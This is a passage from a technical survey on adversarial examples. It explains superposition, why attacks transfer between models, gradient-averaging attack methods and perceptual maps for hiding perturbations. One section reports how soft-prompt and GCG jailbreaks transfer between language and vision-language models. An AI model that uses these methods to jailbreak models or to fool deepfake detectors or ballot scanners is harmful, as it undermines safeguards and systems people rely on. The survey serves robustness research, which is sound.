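On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizable share of the successful attacks at small budgets, while at larger budgets most attacks changed features that the networks shared. Exploiting a bug apparently takes a smaller change than reversing a feature. Adversarial training protected against bugs and raised the budget needed to reverse features to about 32/255. Bugs were also fragile, because when Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of the attacks designed not to transfer reverted to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary attacks kept the wrong one. They caution that the two kinds of attack probably form a continuum.

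If networks share features but not bugs, averaging perturbations over many networks should leave mostly the features. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this with 270 networks in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, and outlines of the original objects appeared in what had looked like noise.

### More features than dimensions

The other explanation starts from superposition, a network's storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose the network represents each feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation aᵢ. To read feature j, the network projects h onto vⱼ:

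vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all i ≠ j.

The term aⱼ is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, each contributing in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. Directions at right angles don't interfere, but a layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other. Superposition usually works anyway because most features are inactive on any given input, so most terms in the sum are zero.

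For example, three directions in a plane can point 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair of features has an overlap of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with a₁ = 0.8, the three readouts are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Networks commonly replace negative values with zero, which here recovers the original activations exactly.

An attacker who can change each activation by up to 0.3 can lower a₁ to 0.5 and raise the other two to 0.3. The readout of feature 1 is then 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.2, whereas without overlap it would be 0.5. If the network detects a feature when its readout is above 0.4, it now fails to detect feature 1, even though that feature is still the most active of the three. If the attacker's budget instead limits the L2 norm of the change, the overlap makes the attack √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.22 times as strong. With k features spread evenly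 over m dimensions, the factor is √(k/m).

A crowded arrangement doesn't always cause errors. In this one, each readout equals 1.5aⱼ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), so the most active feature always has the highest readout, and a classifier that only picks the highest would make no mistakes. Such a classifier becomes vulnerable when the overlaps are unequal.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. Such a network uses superposition only if its features are sparse, so they varied superposition by training 30 networks with each feature active in anywhere from 10% to 100% of the inputs. They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Attacks caused larger errors in networks that stored more features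 per dimension, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

They then tested the reverse effect by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable than the earlier ones at the same sparsity, and they stored fewer features per dimension. This comparison is cleaner than the one across sparsity levels, where the inputs change along with the superposition. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well.

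The evidence from real networks is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in them. They compared versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, adversarially trained at different strengths. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders had lower reconstruction errors on more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also simplify the activations in another way, such as making them vary along fewer directions. Attacking with projected gradient descent raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by weakly activating many interfering features, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

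Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They too used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. Adversarial training sometimes doubled that number on two-class problems, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. That a network can become more robust while its superposition increases is hard to reconcile with superposition being the main cause of vulnerability, although both teams rely on autoencoders that may miscount features.

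### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and uses them to compute a score for each class. An attack counts only if the network's answer changes and the right answer does not.

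Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let wᵢ be the direction along which the network reads class i. A perturbation δ raises the target's score relative to the original class's score by (w_target − w_original) · Wδ. The best perturbation under an L2 budget follows the gradient of this difference:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_original).

For each class i, the trained networks used roughly the same direction, vᵢ, to store the class and to read it. The evidence for class i should therefore change in proportion to vᵢ · (v_target − v_original), even if class i is neither the target nor the original.

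In one of their three-class models, an attack can exploit an unrelated class. The directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). To turn class 2 into class 1, the formula changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so the largest change is to class 3. Take an input with evidence (0.4, 0.5, 0), which the model correctly assigns to class 2. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for class 3 raises the score for class 1 to 0.47 and lowers the score for class 2 to 0.43. The model then assigns the input to class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71) instead, changing the evidence for class 3 wouldn't help this attack. Both models fit three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine which perturbations work.

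Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the direction predicted by the formula. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Much of this agreement is expected, since the formula gives the best L2 attack on a linear classifier.

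Removing the superposition is a more informative test. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 75.8% at two classes per dimension, 31.0% at three and 11.1% at four. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to the others, attacks between the others did not change the evidence for that class.

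The same formula predicts when attacks transfer between networks. It depends only on how the directions overlap, so two networks have the same best attacks if one network's arrangement of directions is a rotation of the other's. Networks trained on independent evidence arranged their classes differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When every class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

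To test the prediction on real pictures, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how far each successful perturbation pushed the picture towards every class and compared this with the prediction from the overlaps. They left out the original and target classes, for which the prediction is bound to be right. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other kinds of network showed the same trend. One perturbation that changed a picture's classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps.

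This pattern can also appear without a narrow layer. In a model without one, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. But compression itself probably causes some of the correlation. With a two-dimensional layer, the scores for all ten classes depend on two numbers, so a push towards one class necessarily changes the other scores.

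Another result from the same transformers suggests that superposition in the last layer is not the main source of their vulnerability. At a budget of 2/255, their accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions for the ten classes and 13.8% with ten. Giving each class its own dimension changed which perturbations worked but hardly affected how many attacks succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers could still be the cause, but Stevinson and colleagues examined it only in a preliminary way.

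### How the two explanations differ

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause them, and that its importance will vary with the model and the attack. The evidence fits the more limited claim better. A network trained on Nakkiran's black and white pictures became vulnerable through overfitting alone. The cat-and-dog classifier with two measurements stores its two features without overlap, but an attacker can still reverse its answer.

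According to both explanations, attacks act on features the network uses for ordinary inputs, and models trained on similar data should share weaknesses. Both can also account for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a new model can learn something real from them.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data, so if a faint texture predicts "dog" but a small change can reverse the texture, any model that relies on it is vulnerable, however many dimensions the model has. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute fragility to how a model represents the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one model and fragile in another.

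Reducing the overlap between features throughout a real network, while keeping its training data and the features it uses, could separate the two explanations. Robustness should rise if overlap is the problem and stay about the same if the features themselves are. The toy experiments can't settle this, because in the evidence task a feature never conflicts with the right answer unless the network mixes it with others.

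Another test would use models that learned different arrangements of the classes from the same data. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes differently each time, at least in the last layer. If attacks depend mainly on the arrangement, few should transfer between such models, and one model should learn little from relabelled attacks on another. If they depend instead on fragile features in the data, most should still transfer.

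## Why an attack made on one model works on another

An attack transfers if the direction that misleads the surrogate also misleads the attacked model. For small perturbations, the gradients of the two models show how far this holds. Let g be the gradient of the attacked model's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker who has only the surrogate takes the best L2 step for that model, δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. By the first-order expansion, the attacked model's loss then changes as follows:

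rise in loss ≈ g · δ = ε · (g · ĝ)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this condition and compared it with the white-box case, where the rise is ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

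For example, suppose the attacked model is the three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −3, 1), which gives the cat picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.5. The formula is exact for a linear model if we measure the fall in the score instead of the rise in the loss. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.3 and can choose between two surrogates, both of which also label the picture a cat.

| Surrogate's weights | cos θ | Perturbation | Surrogate's new score | Attacked model's new score |
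|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 2) | 0.89 | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1, −2) | −0.09 | (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Each attack misleads its own surrogate. The attack computed on (1, −2, 2) also misleads the attacked model, lowering its score by 1.0, compared with 1.12 for a white-box attack. The one computed on (2, 1, −2) makes the attacked model slightly more confident that the picture shows a cat.

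In high dimensions a much smaller cosine is enough. With 150,528 inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the target's gradient, so a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gives a perturbation 39 times as effective as random noise of the same length. To succeed, that perturbation would need to be ten times as large as the smallest white-box perturbation. In the earlier example with equal weights, each input would change by 1.7 brightness steps instead of a sixth of a step, which is still hard to see.

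### What makes transfer more likely

Demontis and colleagues use the formula to separate the factors that affect transfer. One is ‖g‖₂, the length of the attacked model's gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. They trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. The strongly regularised version had shorter gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. Gradient lengths can be compared only between classifiers of the same kind. Another factor is how closely the two models' gradients align, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker can improve the alignment by choosing a surrogate similar to the attacked model.

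The formula leaves out a third influence, which comes from the attacker's search for a point where the surrogate's loss is high. Some of these points exist only because of accidents in the surrogate's training data. To measure this, Demontis and colleagues propose training the surrogate repeatedly on fresh samples from the same source and calculating the variance of its loss at the attacked input. If the variance is large, the loss there may not be high even for a second copy of the surrogate trained on other data. Simpler models have a more stable loss and usually make better surrogates, so regularisation can make a model both harder to attack and more useful for attacking others.

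Transfer also depends on how far the attacker changes the input. An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate stops just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, and the attacked model's boundary may be slightly further away. Attacks transfer better when they use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

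The gradient is the best direction for an attack, but many others may be good enough. Suppose an attack works if it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of the largest rise the budget allows. Then any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α works. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that one can find 1/α² such directions at right angles to each other (rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs). If a fifth of the largest rise is enough, there are 25.

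They used this result to count attack directions on handwritten digits. With a limit of 5 on the L2 size of the perturbation, a small fully connected network had an average of 44 attack directions per digit, and 25 of these also misled a deeper network. Random perturbations from the space spanned by the directions misled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about 2 out of 15, although random perturbations from that space still misled the second network 63% of the time. The limit of 5 was generous, since the 4 and the 9 that Goodfellow compared are only 2.83 apart.

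So much overlap suggests that the models' decision boundaries lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between boundaries by moving images of digits in the attack direction until each model changed its answer. One network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's was typically within 0.32 of it. When they gave the second network an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew only to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3 would therefore usually cross both boundaries.

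Some of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then moved each image an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. This attack uses no surrogate model, but it lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from almost 100% to 76%. Linear and quadratic classifiers that did not depend on this direction had low accuracy, so accurate ones must share a weakness to it.

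Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in each image of a 3 or a 7, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, because neither pixel alone predicts the label. A quadratic classifier can, because it can multiply the two pixels together and read the label from the sign of the product. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, the linear classifier was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient attacks, and the quadratic one was vulnerable to a change of sign in the central pixels. Neither attack worked on the other classifier, so an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to mislead both.

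### Ensembles, momentum and varied inputs

Following the surrogate's gradient too closely can reduce transfer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, taking ten small steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but cut the rate on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from 54.6% to 36.5%. The extra steps apparently exploit details of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 does not share.

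A toy calculation shows why attacking several surrogates together should help. Suppose every network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all networks, with length 1, and a part of its own, with length 2, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. The gradients of any two networks then have a cosine of 1/5, or 0.2. If the attacker averages the gradients of n surrogates, the common part keeps its length while the separate parts partly cancel, leaving a length of 2/√n. The cosine with a new network's gradient becomes

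1/√(5(1 + 4/n)),

which is 0.32 for four surrogates and 0.40 for sixteen. It can't exceed 0.45, because the surrogates reveal nothing about the attacked network's own part. (Elsayed and colleagues used an ensemble to look for perturbations that would transfer to human viewers.)

Momentum gets a similar averaging effect from a single surrogate. The attacker keeps a running total v of the gradients from all the steps so far and moves in the direction of its signs:

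v ← μv + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁ and x ← Π(x + α · sign(v)).

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts every step on the same scale, and μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. If a pixel's rescaled gradient is 0.5, then −0.4, then 0.5, the total with μ = 1 is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The total stays positive, so the pixel's value keeps increasing at the second step instead of reversing. Changes favored by the surrogate's gradient at only one point on the path tend to cancel.

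Varied inputs work in much the same way. Before each gradient calculation, the attacker randomly resizes, crops or shifts the picture, as in attacks on physical objects, so the perturbation can't depend on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. According to *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026), researchers introduced both momentum and varied inputs to stop attacks from overfitting the surrogate.

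More than a hundred methods now exist for making attacks transfer more often, but their developers have often tested them under different conditions. Wang and colleagues retested many of them with the same 1,000 pictures, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows success rates for some methods that change how the attacker uses gradients. The last column averages the results for seven other networks with standard training, including VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT.

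| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 71.7% |

Variance tuning in effect replaces each gradient with an average of the gradients at nearby pictures, and GRA also uses gradients from nearby pictures. The methods that average this way greatly improved transfer, while their success rate on the surrogate hardly fell.

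Several newer methods did worse than plain momentum. On the same seven networks, three of them averaged 25.0%, 25.9% and 31.5%, compared with 34.3% for momentum. Two of the three build on the ten-step attack without momentum, and they did improve on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies probably did not compare methods fairly.

Vision transformers remain harder to attack from a convolutional surrogate. To address this, Shaar and colleagues encode the picture with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, alter the compressed code instead of the pixels, and decode the result. The perturbations are smoother and cover larger areas. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 86.5% of pictures across four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. On four other convolutional networks, it did slightly worse than one of the earlier methods.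 The attack penalises pixel changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them, so larger perturbations may account for some of the gain on transformers.

### The same function with different representations

Models trained for the same task take the same inputs and give similar outputs, but their internal representations can differ greatly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on internal representations transfer only between models that arrange their representations in similar ways.

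Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one network has representation φ(x) and output weights w, and a second has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including perturbed ones. Every attack on the input therefore has the same effect on both networks.

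Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's changes by (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ), which is usually different. For example, let the first network have w = (1, 0) and φ(x) = (0.7, 0.2), which gives a score of 0.7. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives a second network with weights (0, 1), representation (−0.2, 0.7), and the same score. Adding (−1, 0) to the representation lowers the first score to −0.3 but leaves the second at 0.7. If the rotation were 180 degrees, the same attack would raise the second score to 1.7.

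To find out what happens on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack on the first network under an L2 budget is δ = εw/‖w‖₂. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

R = w · (Qw)/‖w‖₂²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its average is 0, its variance is 1/H, and its average size, ignoring sign, is about √(2/(πH)). For a representation with 512 dimensions this is 0.035, so typically only about 3.5% of the effect carries over, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. The chance that a fifth or more carries over, in either direction, is less than one in ten thousand.

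Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never compute exactly the same function and that they differ by more than a rotation, so the team tested the idea on three kinds of trained model.

One experiment used ten ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. The aim was to find a single perturbation that would make the networks assign 20 pictures of one class to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the surrogates, the networks used to find them, or slightly less well. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the surrogates but had little effect on new networks, though some at the first layer partly transferred. Using up to seven surrogates instead of one did not help. For pixel attacks, this may be because single surrogates already worked so well that there was little left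 to gain.

For language models, the attack on representations was a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 embeddings that the attacker can adjust freely because they don't have to match real tokens. Gupta and colleagues computed soft prompts on eight models and tried them on other models with embeddings of the same length. The prompts mostly did not increase harmful answers on the other models. Success on the models used to compute the prompts also varied widely between runs, which weakens the evidence.

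By contrast, soft prompts consistently transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model, often without any loss of success. Gupta and colleagues made these versions by training the model further on three sets of examples. The versions' internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Another similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, which doesn't change when a model's representations are rotated, so two models can score highly even if attacks on their representations don't transfer.

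### Pictures and text given to vision-language models

Adversarial pictures transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial text transfers between language models. But two groups reported in 2024 that picture-based jailbreaks hardly transferred between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, even when the attacker computed the picture using eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain this difference.

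In the models Gupta and colleagues studied, a vision encoder converts the picture into vectors, and a projector maps these into the language model's embedding space. They suggest that text is the real input to such a model, while a picture acts more like a change to its internal representations. No two models they measured had similar picture vectors just after the projector. When they altered those vectors directly, taking only the language model into account, the attacks did transfer.

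Still, Gupta and colleagues prove that models that compute the same function share every attack on the input, which includes pictures. The failures to transfer therefore imply that vision-language models respond differently to attacked pictures, even if they agree about ordinary ones. Dissimilar projectors are a plausible cause. Other studies have produced pictures that transfer between vision-language models, but, as Gupta and colleagues point out, those attacks differed in aim or method. Some altered the meaning of the picture, some were meant only to elicit toxic language in general, and others were meant to produce one specific output. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, has to make the model comply with many different requests.

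To test whether text attacks transfer, Gupta and colleagues ran the token search GCG on pairs of vision-language models (the surrogates) and tried the resulting strings, without images, on 14 others. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the attacked models. Success tended to be higher when the attacked model contained the same language model as the surrogates, but sharing a vision encoder made little difference. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of about 24% for strings that Zou and colleagues computed on the open model Vicuna in 2023 and tried on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Developers have since replaced all four of those closed models.

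### When transfer is strong and when it is weak

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack directly but can make it a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed attacks on standard and robust versions of four small ImageNet models, then tried them on standard and robust versions of eight larger models. The attack used momentum and averaged the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives the larger models' accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 16/255, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

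| Surrogates | Robust models attacked | Standard models attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust surrogates were better against both groups, and the difference was much larger when the attacked models were robust too. Based on the formula, this could be because different robust models learn similar features, which would make their gradients point in similar directions. Awad and colleagues also attribute the result to shared robust features. But the budget of 16/255 is four times that of the main ImageNet leaderboard, and the advantage might differ for smaller perturbations.

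The characteristics two models need to share also depend on the attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Pretraining is earlier training on a different task, here recognising either objects or faces. They altered 2,000 manipulated pictures with a version of AutoAttack and with a Carlini–Wagner attack that averaged over random transformations, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and the attacked detector shared one characteristic, with the others held fixed.

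| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The large effect of pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from the same few public models. An attacker may therefore be able to build a suitable surrogate without knowing the attacked model's architecture or training data. The Carlini–Wagner attack also transferred better overall than AutoAttack, with average success rates of 19.5% and 7.2% respectively. An attack that varies its inputs and pushes past the boundary by a set margin would be expected to transfer better, although Mamede and colleagues did not test those two properties separately.

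In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, what mattered was how similarly the networks arranged their features.

### Why a failed transfer proves little

An attack made on a surrogate model can fail on the target model because the target's gradient is small or because the two models' gradients point in different directions. Only a small gradient is evidence that the target is robust, and a test with one surrogate can't show why the attack failed.

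The deepfake detectors show how such a test can make a model look safer than it is. When Mamede and colleagues used each of two attacks on the detector it was computed for, it succeeded on more than 99% of pictures. With a typical surrogate, the average success rates against other detectors were 7.2% and 19.5%. But when they counted an attack as successful if a perturbation from at least one other detector worked on a given picture, the average rate was 96.4%. It was still 64.5% after they excluded surrogates that had the same architecture as the attacked detector or whose training data contained all of its manipulated pictures. The last two rates are upper bounds, because a real attacker would have to submit many versions of each picture or know in advance which would work.

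In another study, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They computed attacks for each one from its labels alone, printed and scanned the results, and showed them to the other seven. VGG-16 misread no more than 0.2% of the attacks meant for other classifiers, and the small network ResNet-20 no more than 1.0%. At the other extreme, a transformer called CaiT misread 40.8% of the attacks computed for a linear classifier. (One classifier misread exactly 50% of every other model's attacks. Half the bubbles were blank and half filled, so it may have given the same answer every time.)

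The near-zero rates are weak evidence about the classifiers' boundaries, because printing and scanning destroyed much of the perturbation. For six of the eight classifiers, the printed attacks failed even on the model that Acharya and colleagues had computed them for. Without printing, the same method at the same budget had reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 27%.

Their digital tests compare transfer with a direct attack. For each classifier, they trained a surrogate to imitate its answers, then computed an attack on the surrogate with an L∞ budget of 16/255. A ResNet-20 built from spiking units, which communicate in pulses, remained 99.0% accurate under the transferred attack. Square Attack, which queries the classifier directly, reduced its accuracy to 2.0% at the same budget. The surrogate was a poor imitation, since it classified only 68.2% of ordinary bubbles correctly. However, a good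 imitation did not guarantee transfer either. The surrogate for CaiT classified 99.8% of bubbles correctly, yet the transferred attack had no effect, while Square Attack halved CaiT's accuracy. At double the budget, the transferred attack also halved it.

Acharya and colleagues also use low transfer as a defence, by combining classifiers that rarely make the same mistakes and requiring them to agree. Attacks that worked on single classifiers did not get past any of the eight combinations they tried. An attacker might respond by combining one perturbation for each model, which misled both models when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits this way.

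A developer cannot feasibly test a model against every surrogate an attacker might build. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, therefore propose testing it against at least one similar surrogate and at least one dissimilar one, and estimating the overall risk from the results. They suggest measuring similarity by CKA and counting a surrogate as similar above about 0.55 and dissimilar below about 0.35, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. They have not tested whether a few surrogates chosen this way give a good estimate. A developer who has the model's parameters can avoid much of the uncertainty by attacking the model directly.

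## How attacks stay below what people see and hear

A perturbation that misleads a model may also have to go unnoticed by people. Norms predict this poorly because they measure how much the pixel values change, but not where the change is or what surrounds it. For example, if a picture consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 0.6. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that is an L2 change of 233, but the picture looks the same. Noise that changes every value by the full L∞ budget of 4/255 has an L2 norm of only 6.1.

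In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) notes that slight rotations have the same effect and that, conversely, erasing a few important edges can greatly change how a picture looks even if the norm of the change is small.

### Norms against human thresholds

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested which changes people notice. They showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, and stopped when they first saw a difference from the original. This smallest detectable change is called a just-noticeable difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

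A norm alone does not determine whether people notice a change, because different changes to the same photograph became noticeable at widely different norms. In the macaw photograph, the typical participant noticed a perturbation from projected gradient descent at an L2 norm of about 1,049, which averages 2 of the 255 brightness steps per value. An even shift of every value towards mid-grey became noticeable only at 4,402, or 8.5 steps per value. The L∞ norm at which changes became noticeable also varied. In the cat photograph, it was 35 steps for a change to a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels and 12 steps for a change to a square of 101 × 101 pixels.

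Another comparison rules out every norm of this kind. The general p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with L2 as the case p = 2 and L∞ as the limit for very large p. Changing s values by a steps each gives a norm of a · s^(1/p), wherever those values are in the picture. But participants noticed changes to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at 37 steps, and needed 62 steps when the 288 values lay scattered at random. Colour mattered too. On the panda, the threshold was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 steps for 96 scattered pixels that changed in all three colours.

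Sen and colleagues also tried three other measures: structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns; the earth mover's distance between the pictures' brightness values; and the distance between activations in an image network's last hidden layer. None of them matched the participants' thresholds. The 3-norm came closest, but it still varied considerably. Participants could look back at the original at any time, so their thresholds are probably lower than those of someone who sees only the altered picture.

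### Just-noticeable-difference maps

Attackers can find a better guide in image compression, where engineers also need to know how much error each part of a picture can hide. A just-noticeable-difference map gives each pixel its own threshold for visible change, usually by combining two effects.

Luminance adaptation makes the visibility of a change depend on the background, because the eye is more sensitive to relative differences in brightness than to absolute ones. In the version that *GreedyFool* (2020) uses, the visibility threshold is lowest, at 3 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, where the brightest pixel in the immediate neighbourhood has a value of 127. The threshold is higher in darker and lighter surroundings. By this estimate, even a budget of 4/255 could produce visible noise on plain mid-grey.

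The other effect is contrast masking (unrelated to gradient masking), in which strong variation hides a weaker change on top of it. Noise that shows on a clear sky can disappear in grass. The map in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) therefore sets a higher threshold where brightness varies more sharply around the pixel. It also allows larger changes to blue than to red or green, because the eye is less sensitive to blue. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) corrects for the overlap between luminance adaptation and texture masking, since simply adding the two would count part of the effect twice.

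An attacker can use such a map as a budget. In *Active Image Indexing* (2022), the altered picture is

x′ = x + α · H(x) · tanh(v),

where H(x) is the threshold at each pixel, α sets the overall strength, and v holds the numbers that the optimisation adjusts. Since tanh(v) always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than α times its threshold. With α = 1, a grass pixel with a threshold of 12 steps can change by up to 12, and a sky pixel with a threshold of 3 by up to 3.

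Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, instead use the map to redistribute the perturbation from the fast gradient sign method:

1. Compute each pixel's threshold and square it, which exaggerates the difference between smooth and textured areas.
2. Divide by the largest squared threshold in the picture and multiply by ε, so that the most textured pixel gets the full budget.
3. Divide any result below ε/2 by four.
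4. Change each pixel by the resulting amount, in the direction of its gradient sign.

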